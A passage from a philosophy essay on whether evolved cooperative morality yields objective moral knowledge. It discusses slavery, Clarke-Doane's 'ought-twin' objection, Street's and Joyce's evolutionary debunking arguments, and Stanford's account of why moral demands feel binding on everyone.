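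Perhaps an arrangement counts as cooperation only if everyone in it gains, but whether they gain depends on what we compare it with. Enslaved people are far worse off than if they were free, though a captive may be better off enslaved than dead. Roman jurists derived their word for a slave, *servus*, from a verb for sparing captives' lives. Giving way to a stronger rival is also on Curry's list of cooperative strategies, because it saves both sides a fight. To exclude slavery, we must compare it with a situation in which nobody may force anyone else to work. Choosing that comparison already assumes that such force is wrong, which is what the criterion was supposed to prove.

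Other philosophers have tried to extend morality's protection to outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Copp's theory that moral truths depend on the code that would let a society meet its basic needs, including peaceful relations with other societies. This gives a society a reason not to raid neighbours who can fight back, but less reason to spare those who can't. Wong adds a requirement that a morality's justification to the people it governs must not depend on falsehoods. That would condemn slaveholders who told lies about race, but not one who openly said he was stronger.

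Pettit (2023), in *Reply to critics the birth of ethics*, goes further. In his account, people in an imaginary society learn to make commitments on behalf of everyone, so they need to know what is desirable from all sides. Considerations that would impose harm on some people can't support such a commitment. Slaveholders fail Pettit's standard because they couldn't claim to speak for the people they had enslaved. But they could still make commitments to each other and cooperate very effectively, so the requirement to speak for everyone doesn't follow from the benefits of cooperation.

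Human evolution also doesn't seem to settle how far morality extends. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, think that people evolved to favour their own group when outsiders seem threatening and to be more inclusive when they don't. If both tendencies helped our ancestors, we can't use that fact to decide which one to follow.

### Whether moral knowledge settles what to do

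A slaveholder might accept every fact about cooperation and still ask why he should care. A recent objection to realism makes this problem much more general. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson argues that when we talk about what is good or what we ought to do, we often express truths that don't depend on our minds, and that we know many of them. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane agrees and calls this kind of realism "cheap", but argues that knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do.

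Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community guides its decisions with a similar word, "ought-twin", but the word picks out a different property, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. Even if we know both facts, we still have to decide which to act on. It doesn't help to say that we ought to do what we ought to do, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

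Clarke-Doane answers four replies on Williamson's behalf:

- **People can know what they ought to do without wanting to do it.** He accepts that this may be true, but his question is about what to decide, not about what motivates us.
- **"Ought" may pick out a more natural property than "ought-twin" does.** He borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. If all the foods that one community likes contain a certain chemical element, its word may pick out a more natural property, but this doesn't give it better taste.
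- **There may be no such property as the one "ought-twin" is supposed to name.** Even so, we could ask whether to be guided by what we ought to do. As Simon Blackburn put it, "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."
- **Knowing what we ought to do may simply be the same as settling what to do.** If "settling" is a factual relation, there will be a twin of that relation too, and we can ask which to go by. If it is a commitment, then the last step is not a piece of knowledge, which is what non-cognitivists have always said.

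Clarke-Doane insists that someone who agrees that they ought to do something, all things considered, can still wonder whether to do it without being confused or weak-willed. Many people will find this remaining question hard to grasp. He is surely right that a decision is more than a belief, but this is a modest point. A patient who knows that a drug will cure her must still decide to take it, and nobody concludes that medicine isn't objective. The objection counts against realists who expect moral facts to settle our decisions, but not against the independence of moral truth.

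Morality as cooperation offers a partial answer. Most people want what cooperation brings, so once they know that a rule promotes it, they usually have little left to decide. Sterelny and Fraser accept that moral facts motivate us only because of what human beings happen to be like. They think we are moral because, for most of us most of the time, being moral is in our interests. But this gives no reason to be moral to a slaveholder who does better by excluding other people from the cooperative arrangement.

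### Why evolved beliefs would be true

The evidence that morality evolved for cooperation may also count against moral knowledge. Koon (2021) says in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that this sort of evidence motivates two well-known sceptical arguments, by Sharon Street and Richard Joyce.

*Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (Hopster, 2018) reconstructs Street's 2006 argument in detail. The argument begins with tendencies that natural selection gave us, such as the urge to protect our children. If these tendencies had been very different, our considered moral judgments would have been different too. Street then asks realists whether there is any relation between natural selection and the moral truth. If there is none, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the true judgments, since people might have judged instead that infanticide is admirable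 or that plants matter more than human beings. Realists could reply that there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped moral truths had more descendants. Street thinks there is a better scientific explanation. Ancestors who felt that they should look after their children would have had more surviving children whether or not the feeling was correct.

Joyce argues that we can explain where people got their moral concepts, and why they hold their moral beliefs, without mentioning any moral truths. We explain beliefs about witches without supposing that witches exist, and we conclude that we have no reason to believe in them. He thinks we should treat moral truths the same way and give up our claims to moral knowledge.

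Klenk (2021) answers this objection briefly, saying that the evolutionary arguments may not be decisive even if they succeed, that philosophers still dispute why an evolutionary explanation would undermine a moral belief, and that evolution may support realism. These points show that his reply to the semantic challenge is worth having, but they don't show where Street or Joyce goes wrong.

He had examined a related argument more closely in an earlier paper, *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* (Klenk 2018). Darwin imagined in 1871 that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Some philosophers conclude that we should doubt our moral beliefs, because our counterparts in another evolutionary history would have disagreed with us. Klenk replies that if the other history is close to ours, our counterparts won't disagree with us about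 everything. If it is as remote as the bees', they will disagree, but they will be too different from us to count as equally good judges of the same questions.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to undermine all moral beliefs at once, but it is a weaker defense of particular beliefs. A history in which hill people always get the larger share isn't a remote possibility, and the people in it might reason as well as we do.

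The most direct reply comes from realists who say that moral truths are truths about cooperation. If they are right, Street's two explanations are the same, because natural selection favoured ancestors who could tell which conduct would keep their partners cooperating, and learning this meant learning moral truths. Copp uses this argument to conclude that evolution would have led people at least roughly towards the truth.

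Street answers that Copp relies on his own moral intuitions to say what the moral truths are, and that the same evolutionary process produced those intuitions. So it is no surprise that his theory agrees with what evolved people believe.

Her answer is strong against one half of the reductionist's claim. We can check without moral intuitions whether a rule promotes cooperation, by observing groups that adopt it or by working out the payoffs, but we can't check in these ways whether promoting cooperation makes a rule right. The reductionist has explained how people could come to know about cooperation, but still needs a separate argument that this is moral knowledge. Bergman (2021), in *Bargaining and descriptive content*, discusses one attempt to supply that argument, which combines the claim that morality is an adaptation with the theory that what a thought is about depends on what it evolved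 to do. Even if that attempt succeeds, Barkhausen's problem remains, because moral thoughts in the unequal history might have evolved to sustain an unequal rule.

Realists who don't reduce morality to cooperation can question Street's starting point instead. Natural selection didn't equip anyone to discover quantum theory, but people discovered it by reasoning, and they may have learned some moral truths the same way. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong can give reasons, such as the suffering it causes, and those reasons, rather than natural selection, may explain the belief. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) denies that moral reflection is independent of evolution in the way this reply requires.

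### Whether it helps to treat morality as objective

Michael Ruse, another philosopher who draws sceptical conclusions from evolution, thinks that morality promotes cooperation partly by creating the illusion that its rules come from outside us, which leads people to obey them. In 2018 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a more specific account of why seeing morality as objective would be useful.

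Suppose one of the farmers enjoys helping other people the way she enjoys ice cream. She doesn't mind if her neighbour dislikes ice cream, and she likewise wouldn't mind if her neighbour never helped her, so she would go on helping. If she instead sees helping as something morality demands of everyone, the attitude that makes her generous also makes her avoid people who aren't, so she can be generous without being exploited. On Stanford's view, natural selection therefore favoured people who experienced moral demands as binding on everybody.

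The psychologist David Moss, with Montealegre and other colleagues, objects in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025) that people don't consistently see morality this way. They point out that people treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative to a point of view, and that recent studies have found the relative answer more common. They add that later research has cast doubt on the experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues that Sodoma used, in which people gave more relativist answers about distant cultures. Participants may have assumed that someone from a distant culture didn't fully understand the act.

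Moss and colleagues propose that people call a moral question objective or relative to show how much disagreement they will tolerate, and tested this in five studies. In the first, participants thought relativists were more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, had better moral character and would make more desirable partners. The second had the same results, except that participants also considered objectivists more serious about morality. In the third, which used concrete moral issues, the results depended on whether the person being judged agreed with the participant. In the fourth, participants changed their own answers when the researchers asked them to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But in the fifth, simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect.

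The preference for relativists as partners is awkward for Stanford, since one might expect people to choose partners who think morality binds everyone. But his proposal is mainly about how a person judges others, not about who makes a good impression. He could also say that people treat a rule as objective where cooperation depends on it most. Almost nobody thinks the wrongness of genocide is a matter of perspective, while many people think the wrongness of premarital sex is. The fifth study is a problem for Moss and colleagues' own account because it leaves open whether concern for reputation affects what people ordinarily say about morality.

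If Stanford is right, we can explain why moral rules seem objective without assuming that they are. Ruse draws the stronger conclusion that objective morality is redundant. He imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality, and says that people would think and act the same in both. But such worlds are possible only if moral facts are something beyond the facts about how people live together. For Sterelny and Fraser, two worlds with the same facts about cooperation must have the same moral facts, so Ruse's example is impossible.

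Stanford's proposal is a stronger challenge to the idea of a single standard. The farmer needs to feel that her rule binds everyone, and this feeling would protect her equally well whichever workable rule her village chose. People raised to divide a pot 3 and 1 could feel that everyone ought to divide it that way, just as people raised on equal shares feel that everyone ought to share equally. Neither group's conviction is therefore much evidence that there is only one fair way to divide the pot.
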